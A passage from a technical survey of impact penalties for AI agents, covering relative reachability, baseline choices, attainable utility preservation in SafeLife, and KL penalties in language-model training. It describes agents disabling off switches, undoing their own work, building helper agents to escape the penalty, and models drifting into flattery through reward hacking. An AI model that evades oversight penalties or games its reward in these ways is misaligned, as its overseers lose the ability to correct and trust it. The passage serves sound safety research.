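The penalty for the fire is only twice the penalty for the egg, because the formula counts states, not what people lose. Giving the cupboard more positions would not change that ratio. The result is more worrying for a room of vases, each either intact or broken for good. Each breakage halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2^k. The first vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth less than 0.001. Relative reachability does distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, as its designers intended, but it barely distinguishes ten from a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states far more than others. They suggest giving each state a weight,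 perhaps learned from human feedback, which would bring back some of the work of specifying what matters.

### Three baselines and how each one fails

The deviation measure also needs a baseline, which is the state it compares the current state with. The starting-state baseline is the world as the agent first found it. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise baseline, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action.

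The table shows what relative reachability with γ below 1 encourages under each baseline. The first two columns come from experiments and the third from an argument about a hypothetical house.

| Baseline | Sushi on a belt | Vase on a belt | Door left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Rescues the vase | Closes the door |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | Closes the door |
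| Stepwise | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase | Leaves the door open |

The Sushi world shows how a penalty can cause **interference**. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which has nothing to do with the sushi. Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi. The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for this loss even though the agent didn't cause it, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time, scoring 0.8 on a scale where 0 is the bad behaviour and 1 is the ideal. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, the score fell to 0.

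Unreachability passed this test only because the penalty did not affect the agent's choices. Krakovna explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the agent cannot restore the starting position in this world whatever it does, so the penalty is constant.

**Offsetting.** The inaction baseline solves the sushi problem, because the person would also have eaten if the agent had done nothing. It fails when the task is to prevent something. In another test world, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. Inaction would have left the vase broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every remaining step. The best policy is therefore to take the vase off, collect the points and put it back on the belt. Here, too, an agent with no penalty scored a nearly perfect 0.98, while an agent with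 the discounted relative reachability penalty scored 0.

With γ = 1, relative reachability gives the agent no reason to offset the rescue. The agent can still break an intact vase, so rescuing it closes off no state. But this version of the penalty does not penalize any change that the agent could reverse.

**Delayed effects.** The stepwise baseline penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, and undoing the action later does not remove the penalty. This removes the agent's reason to put the vase back. In its simplest form, though, the baseline misses delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step.

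The usual fix is an inaction rollout. A simulator runs the world forward twice with the agent doing nothing, once from the state its action produced and once from the baseline state, and the penalty is based on the difference between the two futures. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go of the vase.

Krakovna and colleagues found a case that this repair does not cover. An agent must open the front door of its house to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, both simulated futures include a broken vase, and closing the door does not undo any of the penalty.

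Suppose the trip is worth 10 points, the penalty for the broken vase is 3, and stopping to close the door loses 1 point. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent scores 7 if it leaves the door open and 6 if it closes it. Under the inaction baseline, which compares the house with one where the agent never went out, it scores 7 if it leaves the door open and 9 if it closes it.

When the agent closes the door or puts the vase back on the belt, it undoes its own work. Lindner and colleagues explain that closing the door undoes a step that was only a means to the task, while putting the vase back undoes what the task was meant to achieve. The inaction baseline encourages both actions, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

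Krakovna proposes using the inaction baseline and letting the task reward prevent the bad kind of undoing. If the agent earns points for every moment the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue, it has no reason to put the vase back. This is reasonable, since the vase's survival is part of the task and designers are fairly good at describing tasks. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent the undoing may also make the agent ignore side effects on the way to earning it, that many tasks have no finished state to reward, and that an agent that keeps earning points after the job is done has a reason to avoid being switched off. They would prefer a baseline that uses a causal model to identify the consequences of the task and protects only those, but they could describe it only for tasks with a definite goal.

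### Why doing nothing is not always safe

In a gridworld, an agent that does nothing stays where it is, but a car on a motorway crashes if its driver does nothing. Lindner and colleagues argue that this makes inaction a poor baseline for any system that needs continuous control. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, because it compares every action with letting go of the wheel at that step. But the inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

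A catastrophic default can leave lesser harms unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road the default is a crash at every moment, so a self-driving car gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. Following the road would be a better default, but it is specific to driving, and the aim was a penalty that works for any task.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a 2020 forum post by Krakovna under the name Vika, gives a grimmer example. An agent accelerates a car along a straight road, and the car then keeps its speed unless the agent brakes. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so doing so adds no penalty, while braking probably would. The inaction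 baseline compares the outcome with one in which the car never set off, which gives the agent a reason to brake.

Krakovna defends the inaction baseline by arguing that a baseline is meant to filter out events the agent did not cause, and need not be safe or desirable. This defence works for the sushi, which the person was going to eat anyway. It is much weaker for a car in motion, because the agent's own driving is the reason that doing nothing now leads to a crash. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, on the grounds that this baseline never penalizes one action twice or penalizes inaction.

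Rollouts have a related flaw. They assume that the agent takes one action and then stops, so a rollout of a robot's jump leaves out anything the robot would do to prepare for landing. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

They also expect trouble in chaotic environments, where any movement eventually changes the weather. Almost every action then has a huge effect compared with a world where the agent stayed still. Changing λ does not help, as in the chemical plant example. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures, so that random disturbances average out. In 2021, they knew of no penalty that did this.

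### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 paper derives a similar penalty from a simpler idea: side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. A robot that has broken the vase cannot later put flowers in it. So the agent gets a bonus for how well it could perform a future task, chosen at random, from wherever its current task has left the world:

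bonus(s) = λ · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

Each future task i is to reach one particular state, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps this takes from s. F(i) is the probability of being given task i, which the paper sets equal for all tasks. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, because 1 − γ is the chance in the model that the task stops at each step. The weight λ sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the bonus becomes the older reward for reversibility.

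This formula has no baseline, so it encourages interference. Krakovna and colleagues say that an incentive to interfere exists if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns a larger total bonus than the default policy, such as doing nothing. In their smallest example, which has two states, the world moves by default from state 0 to state 1 and can never return, as when the sushi is eaten, but the agent can hold it in state 0. Holding it there keeps both future tasks possible and earns a larger bonus than the default whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1). With γ = 0.99, the incentive disappears only if people are at least 100 times as likely to want state 1 as state 0.

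To remove the incentive, the paper adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default policy since the start, which amounts to using the inaction baseline. Both agents then attempt the same future task, and the real agent gets credit only when both have finished:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

Here s′ is the reference agent's state. If the person has eaten the sushi in the reference world, the reference agent can never complete a task that involves sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the dish.

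This provably works in deterministic worlds, where each action has exactly one possible result. The exponent in the real agent's credit is the larger of the two agents' step counts, so it is at least the reference agent's count, Nᵢ(s′). Since γ is below 1, the credit on any task is at most γ^Nᵢ(s′). An agent that follows the default policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it receives exactly that much for every task at every step. No policy can therefore earn a larger total bonus than the default. In these worlds, the bonus also creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

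The result covers only the case where the agent receives the bonus without a task reward. Krakovna and colleagues note that when a task reward draws the agent away from the default, as with the vase on the belt, the bonus can still give it an incentive to undo its work afterwards.

The proof also does not extend to worlds with chance events. In their example, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. But the published algorithm simulates the two agents separately, so the vase may be knocked over in one world and not the other. By a rough calculation, the vase survives in both worlds in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases if the agent does nothing, and in 90% if it guards the vase from the person, so the bonus favours interference again. Making chance events turn out the same way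 in both worlds would fix this. That is easy in a simulator, but the researchers did not know how to do it anywhere else.

### The gridworld experiments of 2020

They tested the bonus in five gridworlds. The Sushi world tests for interference, and the other four test for side effects. The Vase world (not the one with the belt) has a vase on the shortest path to the goal. The Box world is described above. The other two are versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, where the agent has to collect two or three coins with the same number of boxes in the way. It can save time by pushing boxes into places they cannot leave. The coins vanish when collected, so the task itself is irreversible.

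The agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Some had no bonus, others had the reversibility reward, and others had the future-task bonus with or without a baseline. The researchers calculated the exact future-task bonus where they could, and also tried estimating it with a small neural network. The table gives the average number of interferences (for Sushi) or side effects (for the rest) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training.

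| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

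The reversibility reward worked only in the Vase world, where the agent could complete its task without doing anything irreversible. When there were coins to collect, the agent lost the reward as soon as it collected one, so it had no further incentive to be careful with the boxes. The exact future-task bonus with a baseline prevented all side effects and interference in the worlds where the researchers could compute it. With three coins and three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. The network could handle that world, but agents using it still caused about a third as many side effects as agents with no bonus.

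That is a serious limit for a method meant to spare designers from writing lists. A puzzle with three boxes is much smaller than a real kitchen, and the number of states multiplies with every object. The worlds also don't test some of the harder questions, such as offsetting or delayed effects, even though the paper's case for the inaction baseline depends on delayed effects.

How the researchers chose the weight λ is more encouraging. In the 2018 experiments, they picked the value that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, which nobody has outside a test. In 2020, they picked the highest value that still let the agent earn the full task reward, or at least 90% of it with the network. A designer can do that without knowing what the side effects are, though Armstrong and Levinstein's warning about searching for a weight applies here too. *Calibrating Conservatism for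 Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on the related method of attainable utility preservation, replaces the fixed weight with one adjusted during use and gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur.

### Charging only for the final state

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, propose a penalty that needs no calculation of reachability. The designer chooses a distance d between the features of the current state and those of the baseline state. At each step, the agent pays for the change in that distance. As *Low impact agency* sets it out, the charge at step t is

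γ · dₜ₊₁ − dₜ

where dₜ is the distance at step t. Future charges count for less, by a factor of γ per step, so the total for a run of three steps is

(γd₁ − d₀) + γ(γd₂ − d₁) + γ²(γd₃ − d₂) = γ³d₃ − d₀

The middle terms cancel, and d₀ is zero because the agent starts in the baseline state, so only the distance at the end remains. Griffin and colleagues prove that, in general, the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. They also prove exactly when misspecifying the penalty leaves the agent's best policy unchanged, and they bound the error for optimal policies. In their gridworld tests, the penalty prevented side effects while letting agents finish their tasks. It also works with standard learning algorithms that have no model of the world.

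For many jobs, final impact is the right thing to penalize. A robot can move a chair to clean under it and incur no penalty if it puts the chair back. But temporary harm also goes unpenalized. A robot that blocks a fire exit all afternoon and clears it before the end of its shift has no final impact, unless somebody needed the exit. If the baseline is inaction, the problem of the vase on the belt returns, because an agent that rescues the vase and then puts it back ends the run in the same state as if it had done nothing. Someone also has to choose the features and the distance, and any harm that changes none of those features incurs no penalty.

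### Harms that close off no state

Relative reachability and the future-task bonus both measure harm by what the agent can no longer bring about. With γ = 1, a harm that leaves every state reachable incurs no penalty, however much people mind it. Waking a sleeping household is an example, if everyone can go back to sleep. With γ below 1, the agent receives a small penalty, but its size depends on how many steps it takes to restore the earlier state, not on how much being woken bothered people.

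Discounting also shrinks the penalty for distant harm to almost nothing. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner gives the example of breaking vases on the other side of the planet, too far away to register as a loss of the agent's own options. With γ = 0.99, a state 1,000 steps away has a reachability of about 0.00004, so losing it altogether adds almost nothing to the penalty. Distance is also the only difficulty the measure includes, so a state one step away is fully within reach even if taking that step would do terrible damage. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

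Some harms depend on facts about people that counting states doesn't capture. On AXRP, Krakovna discussed Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody cares if the water is ordinary, but the loss may matter a great deal if it is special in some way. Krakovna concluded that an impact measure probably cannot be useful without some information about what people value, which could be included in the description of states or the weights on them. Needing this information gives up part of the original hope that avoiding harm would be easier to specify than human values. Krakovna was unsure how much easier it would then be, but thought a separate penalty for impact would at least make the reward easier for people to interpret.

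Relative reachability also ignores gains in the agent's own power. The 2018 experiments included a world with an off switch that would end the run before the agent reached its goal, unless the agent disabled it. With the inaction baseline, penalties that counted only losses of reachability led the agent to disable the switch, because staying on doesn't make any state less reachable. Penalties that counted both gains and losses did not lead it to disable the switch, but they can also discourage an agent from improving the world. *Low impact agency* describes the same weakness in more powerful systems, where an agent with enough control over the world can change it drastically and still keep its options open.

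## Attainable utility preservation in the SafeLife game

The gridworld penalties in DeepMind's experiments had to track every state the agent might try to reach, and those that counted only lost options did not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) addresses both problems. The designer gives the agent a few extra goals, which can be random, and penalizes it whenever an action raises or lowers its ability to pursue them. AUP's inventors tested it first in gridworlds and then in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. In SafeLife, it reduced side effects by between a quarter and nearly three quarters compared with ordinary training.

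### Paying for changes in ability

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from how designers work in practice, which is to write a reward, watch the agent and correct the reward when something goes wrong. A better reward can redirect a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but it can't undo the damage if the robot breaks expensive equipment. The agent should therefore stay able to do well on the correct reward, even though nobody has written it yet.

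Attainable utility preservation is based on the idea that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to be correlated. Broken equipment hinders almost any goal that involves making things, and spilt paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the correct one too.

The extra goals are reward functions R₁ to R_N, the auxiliary rewards. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total the agent could expect to earn if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued only Rᵢ, as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. The agent trains on

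R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the task reward. The top of the fraction adds up the changes in what the agent could earn, compared with waiting for one step, so AUP uses the stepwise baseline. The bottom is the total it could earn after waiting. Dividing by it stops the penalty from depending on whether the auxiliary rewards come in ones or thousands. The agent never receives any auxiliary reward and only has to estimate how much it could get.

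Suppose a delivery robot has three auxiliary goals and λ is 10. Someone will probably switch the robot off soon, which limits what it could achieve on any goal. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity each option below counts as one action.

| Option | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Task reward | Score under AUP | Score if only losses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
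| Go round the vase | 9.9 | 6.1 | 4 | 9 | 8.9 | 8.95 |
| Knock over the vase | 10 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Disable the off switch | 15 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 12 |

Going round the vase changes the three totals by a combined 0.2, out of 20, so the penalty is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Knocking the vase over changes them by 5, for a penalty of 2.5. Disabling the switch raises all three totals, because a robot that stays on has more time to pursue any goal, and the penalty is 5. The robot goes round the vase. If the penalty counted only decreases, disabling the switch would carry no penalty and would be the best option.

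AUP penalizes both gains and losses in the agent's ability to achieve other goals, because designers must be able to correct the agent's goal. Although getting better at the correct goal is not a problem in itself, an agent that hides in the factory to avoid shutdown also has more ability than one that somebody has switched off, so penalizing only losses would not discourage hiding.

Turner and colleagues tested the formula in five gridworlds, using 30 auxiliary rewards that each assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that looked nine steps ahead with a perfect simulator passed all five tests. It avoided wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. When the researchers penalized only losses, the agent disabled the switch. Five random rewards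 were enough for the agent to pass the crate test.

A version without a simulator failed the off-switch test because of a delay. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the robot stays on, and the robot can still disable the switch on its next step. The formula compares disabling the switch now with waiting a step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal, which would mean disabling the switch one step later. The difference is one point, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give a difference of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points at the researchers' discount factor of 0.996.

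### SafeLife and its fragile green patterns

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, wanted a test so complex that a designer could not foresee every side effect. They based it on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. These rules produce patterns that stay still, patterns that oscillate, and patterns that become chaotic when disturbed.

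In SafeLife, an agent walks around such a grid and can add or remove living cells next to it. It earns three points for each cell it adds to a blue goal area and one for each red cell it removes, and it loses those points if the changes are undone. It gets one more point for reaching the exit. Green patterns lie next to the goals or are tangled up with them, and damaging them doesn't change the reward. They represent costs missing from the reward, and researchers can count the damage to them.

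Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing the board after a run with the inaction baseline. Some levels contain spawners, which create yellow cells at random, so comparing two single boards would count random differences as side effects. They therefore let both boards run on, sample 1,000 states from each and record how often each square holds a cell of a given colour. They then calculate the earth mover's distance between the two records, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell by one square counts as about 0.2, moving it by five counts as about 0.76, and adding or removing one counts as 1. An agent's safety score is this distance for the green cells, and a perfect score is zero.

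Penalizing an agent for disturbing green cells would easily train it to leave them alone. Wainwright and Eckersley call this "cheating" and require any penalty used in training to treat all colours alike. Learning to avoid one listed harm does not show that an agent can avoid others.

They also tried their own simple penalty, which subtracts λ for every cell that differs from the starting board, excluding the goals and the agent itself. On static levels, λ = 1 gave a reasonable compromise, though safety was still poor, and with larger values the agents became inactive. The penalty worked worse on levels with spawners, because it also penalized the agent for yellow cells the agent had not created, which gave it a reason to destroy the spawner.

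### Results of the 2020 experiment

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary reward, which nobody chose for its meaning. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a network to compress each view of the board into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect. For the last 3.9 million steps of a standard run, it learned the task with the AUP penalty while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This penalty left out the scaling used in the 2019 formula.

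The researchers compared these agents with agents trained on the task reward alone using PPO, a standard algorithm, and with agents penalized for every changed cell. The agents trained on sets of eight levels, and the results come from those same levels.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of ordinary training's | AUP's task reward, against ordinary training's | Plain penalty, against AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
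| append-still-easy: add cells to goals on a static board | 27.8% | Higher | Both low on side effects; less reward |
| prune-still-easy: remove red cells from a static board | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects; less reward |
| append-still: as append-still-easy, with more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects; less reward |
| append-spawn: add cells to goals near random spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

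The plain penalty was better at preventing side effects in prune-still-easy and append-still. On a static board, the agent causes nearly every change, so a count of changed cells comes close to the hidden score. But the plain penalty also penalizes the agent for moving a crate out of the way, and the agent earned less reward on all four tasks. AUP penalizes the agent only slightly for changes it can quickly reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can travel between two states in at most k steps each way, the highest total it can get from an auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 differs by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) from one state to the other. With their γ of 0.97, the limit is 1 for a change the agent can reverse in one step and about 33 for an irreversible change.

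The append-spawn result is the most impressive because the board, like most real environments, keeps changing even when the agent does nothing. The agent with the plain penalty wandered erratically. The AUP agent disturbed less than half as many green cells as the ordinary agent and finished in two thirds of the time.

The 27.8% figure calls for more caution because the researchers tuned their settings on append-still-easy and then reused them for the other tasks, so the best result comes from the task they tuned on. In separate runs of the same task on new levels, the same settings left just over half of the side effects, at 98% of the ordinary reward. The outcome evidently depends a good deal on which levels the generator produces. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since even the worst AUP setting they tried caused fewer side effects than ordinary training when every run took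 place on a new level.

The results are more certain than the explanation for them. If AUP works because keeping one ability tends to keep others, adding auxiliary rewards should help, as it did in the gridworlds. In SafeLife, agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did poorly, which surprised the researchers. AUP agents also learned some tasks faster than agents with no penalty. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide them towards the task, in which case some of the benefit may have little to do with preserving options. Another auxiliary reward, a random weighting of the blurred picture of the board, barely helped on three tasks but removed 48% of side effects in append-spawn.

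### Welcome and unwelcome changes

AUP measures how much an agent's abilities change but ignores whether people would welcome the change. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this problem by extending their example of the chemical plant with toxic waste. If the AI running the plant found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its job, it ought to do so, but a penalty on impact would discourage it. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri similarly argue that people might one day want a trustworthy AI to act forcefully against a dangerous one, and AUP would hold it back.

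AUP was originally proposed as a way to keep mistakes correctable, which is a good answer to the carbon case. If an agent passes up a chance to remove carbon dioxide, that benefit is lost, but its designers can add carbon removal to the task reward the next day. They can't repair a poisoned river by changing the reward. Yet AUP may not prevent the poisoning. If all the fish die and none of the auxiliary rewards depends on fish, the agent's abilities barely change and the penalty is close to zero.

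The obvious remedy is to choose auxiliary goals that people care about. In 2019, Turner and colleagues suggested training a factory robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keeping what it had learned as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious job. The robot would then be penalized for anything that interfered with vases, cleanliness or equipment, without anyone having to list the ways this could happen. One goal can cover many harms, so the list of goals would be much shorter than a list of penalties, but people would still have to choose what goes on it. Lindner and colleagues point out that values good enough to distinguish welcome from unwelcome changes in every state are as easy to get wrong as the original reward.

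### Choosing the weight

In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the run, after which the agent could no longer pursue the auxiliary goals. Finishing therefore incurred a penalty of exactly λ, against a task reward of 1, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1. In SafeLife, which has no such simple threshold, raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely.

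Turner and colleagues suggested lowering λ until the agent does something useful, which is the search that Armstrong and Levinstein warned against. In SafeLife, the researchers instead started with λ near zero so that the agent could learn the task, then raised it slowly so that the agent would find a way to do it with fewer side effects. If λ is high from the start, the agent may learn to do nothing.

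Raising λ during training is harmless in a game, but in a real building the agent would do its damage early, while the penalty was still small. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP does not prevent damaging mistakes during training. Schimpf and Fluri add that an agent must explore before it can estimate its auxiliary values. Estimates learned in a simulator may be wrong for the real world, and an agent that explores in the real world instead does so without protection.

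### A helper that escapes the charge

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that a capable agent could avoid the penalty by building a second agent. The penalty depends on what the first agent could do, so the second agent's abilities matter only to the extent that they change the first agent's.

In Armstrong's gridworld, a robot earns its task reward when any robot presses a blue button, and the auxiliary goal is for any robot to press a red one. The robot can build a helper from parts lying nearby. While it assembles them, its quickest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there itself, so its ability to achieve the auxiliary goal doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. It programs the helper to stand still for two turns and then pursue the first robot's goals. Because of those two idle turns, switching the helper on doesn't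 change that ability either. From then on, the first robot does nothing. AUP compares every action with doing nothing, so the penalty stays at zero and doesn't restrain the helper.

Changing the baseline gives only partial protection. Suppose the penalty uses the inaction baseline and a short cut to the blue button passes close to the red one. If the robot takes the short cut, it becomes more able to press the red button and is penalized. If it stays at home and sends a helper, its own distance from the red button doesn't change, so it can avoid that penalty. But it has to give up some control over the helper, because if it could order the helper onto the red button, the helper's position would count as part of the robot's own ability. This baseline still prevents the robot from using an independent helper to avoid the penalty for losing abilities, so the loophole applies only to gains in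 power.

A helper is the clearest example of a wider problem. The penalty depends on what an agent could do, so an agent can reduce it by restricting its own future choices in ways that don't interfere with its plans. For example, a robot that locked its own steering could drive straight past the red button without a penalty, since it could no longer turn and press it.

Turner responded by making the task reward itself the auxiliary reward and penalizing only gains in the agent's ability to achieve it. A helper that makes the task easier then increases the quantity being penalized. This closes many of the loopholes, but a carefully timed helper might still avoid the penalty. The agent could program the helper to waste a turn if it is ready on schedule, so that at each step building it looks no better than pausing. The change also gives up much of the protection against side effects, because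 an agent penalized only for becoming better at its own task has no reason to spare a vase that the task doesn't mention.

A large and varied set of auxiliary goals would make the trick harder, because the helper would have to keep the maker's ability to achieve every goal steady at once. Armstrong accepts this but expects a powerful agent to manage it, and notes that the helper only needs to lower the penalty, not remove it. The SafeLife agents were far from able to build a helper, so their results don't show whether the trick would work. The objection matters most for much more capable agents, for which a general limit on impact would also be most valuable.

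### Later versions and tests

Researchers have published few tests of AUP or its successors in 2025 and 2026. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses a similar penalty but averages only the losses in the agent's imagined values, which leaves out AUP's protection for the off switch. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* provides that protection through separate terms in the agent's utility for deference to people and access to the switch. The other terms are truthfulness, a version of AUP and a bounded task reward. The weights are far enough apart to put the terms in strict order of priority. This work is theoretical and relies on proofs.

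*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the method that adjusts λ during use, keeps the shape of AUP's penalty but replaces the auxiliary values with scores from several reviewers, which can be small language models. After each action it updates the weight:

λ_new = λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss ranges from 0 for a harmless action to 1 for the most harmful, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment to the weight λ. With both α and η at 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01. λ therefore holds steady overall when one action in ten has a loss of 1 and the rest are harmless. If the fallback action is always safe and the reviewers always score it differently from the alternatives, the long-run rate of harm is provably at most α.

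Besides a gridworld comparison with the original AUP, the paper reports a test in text adventure games where players can lie, steal and betray. A language model chose the actions, and five smaller models each scored the options on one concern, such as harm or honesty. In one game, the model had a violation rate of 21.5% and a reward of 54 with no penalty. With a target rate of 10%, it had a violation rate of 10.9% and a reward of 49. With a target of 5%, the violation rate was 6.2% and the reward was 39.5, not far above the 35 it earned by always taking the least harmful option. In a second test, weaker models reviewed code from an agent that might be working against them, and failures again stayed close to the target rate.

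This removes much of the guesswork from choosing λ, though the method controls an average and is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, as the paper concedes. It also depends on somebody noticing the harm. The reviewers in the text games looked for named kinds of wrongdoing, and the loss also measured only named kinds. If nobody records the harm an action causes, the action is counted as harmless and lowers λ.

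## Penalties for departing from human behaviour in language models

The gridworld and SafeLife penalties compare the state of the world with a baseline state. For language models, developers more often compare the model's behaviour with that of a model that imitates human text, and penalize departures from it. They do not have to name harms in advance. They hope that a model that still writes much as people do will also avoid most of what people avoid.

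### Training from human feedback

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers estimate one from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model that already imitates human text writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people mark which answer they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. A wider gap between two scores means people are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 corresponds to a 95% chance. The scores serve as the proxy reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to increase it.

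The reward model also learns to reward features that merely tend to accompany good answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists length, politeness, formatting and agreement with the user among them. Producing these features is often easier than improving the answer, so training encourages them.

The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives in this form. For each prompt x, training maximises

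E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the model's answer, r is the reward model's score, and π is the policy in training. The reference policy, π_ref, is often the same model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β is the penalty weight. The KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

summed over all possible answers. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

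The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. It also helps the model keep its existing abilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when β is zero, nothing keeps the model close to its earlier version, so it may lose much of what it had learned. The paper traces the formula to control theory and its use in language models to 2019.

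### What the penalty does to a flattering answer

The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the formula. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective, so r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the formula.

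Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. The reference policy gives a flattering answer 1% of the time and an honest one 99% of the time, and the reward model scores the flattering answer 3 units higher than the honest one.

| β | Factor exp(3/β) | Probability of flattery | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 20 | 17% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 403 | 80% | 3.2 |
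| 0.1 | About 10¹³ | Almost 100% | 4.6 |

At β = 1, the flattering answer has a weight of 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 against 0.99 for the honest one, so its probability is 17%. Halving β squares the factor of 20, so the model usually flatters. Flattery becomes more likely than honesty once β falls below about 0.65, but a developer could calculate that threshold only if they knew how much the reward model overrates flattery.

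The formula treats a rare good answer the same way. If the reference policy produces an ingenious proof 1% of the time and the reward model scores it 3 units higher than the other answers, its probability also rises to 17% at β = 1. A developer who raises β to suppress flattery suppresses the proof just as much. A high enough reward can make any answer likely unless its reference probability is exactly zero, and language models give almost every string of words some small probability.

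### How the true reward rises and then falls

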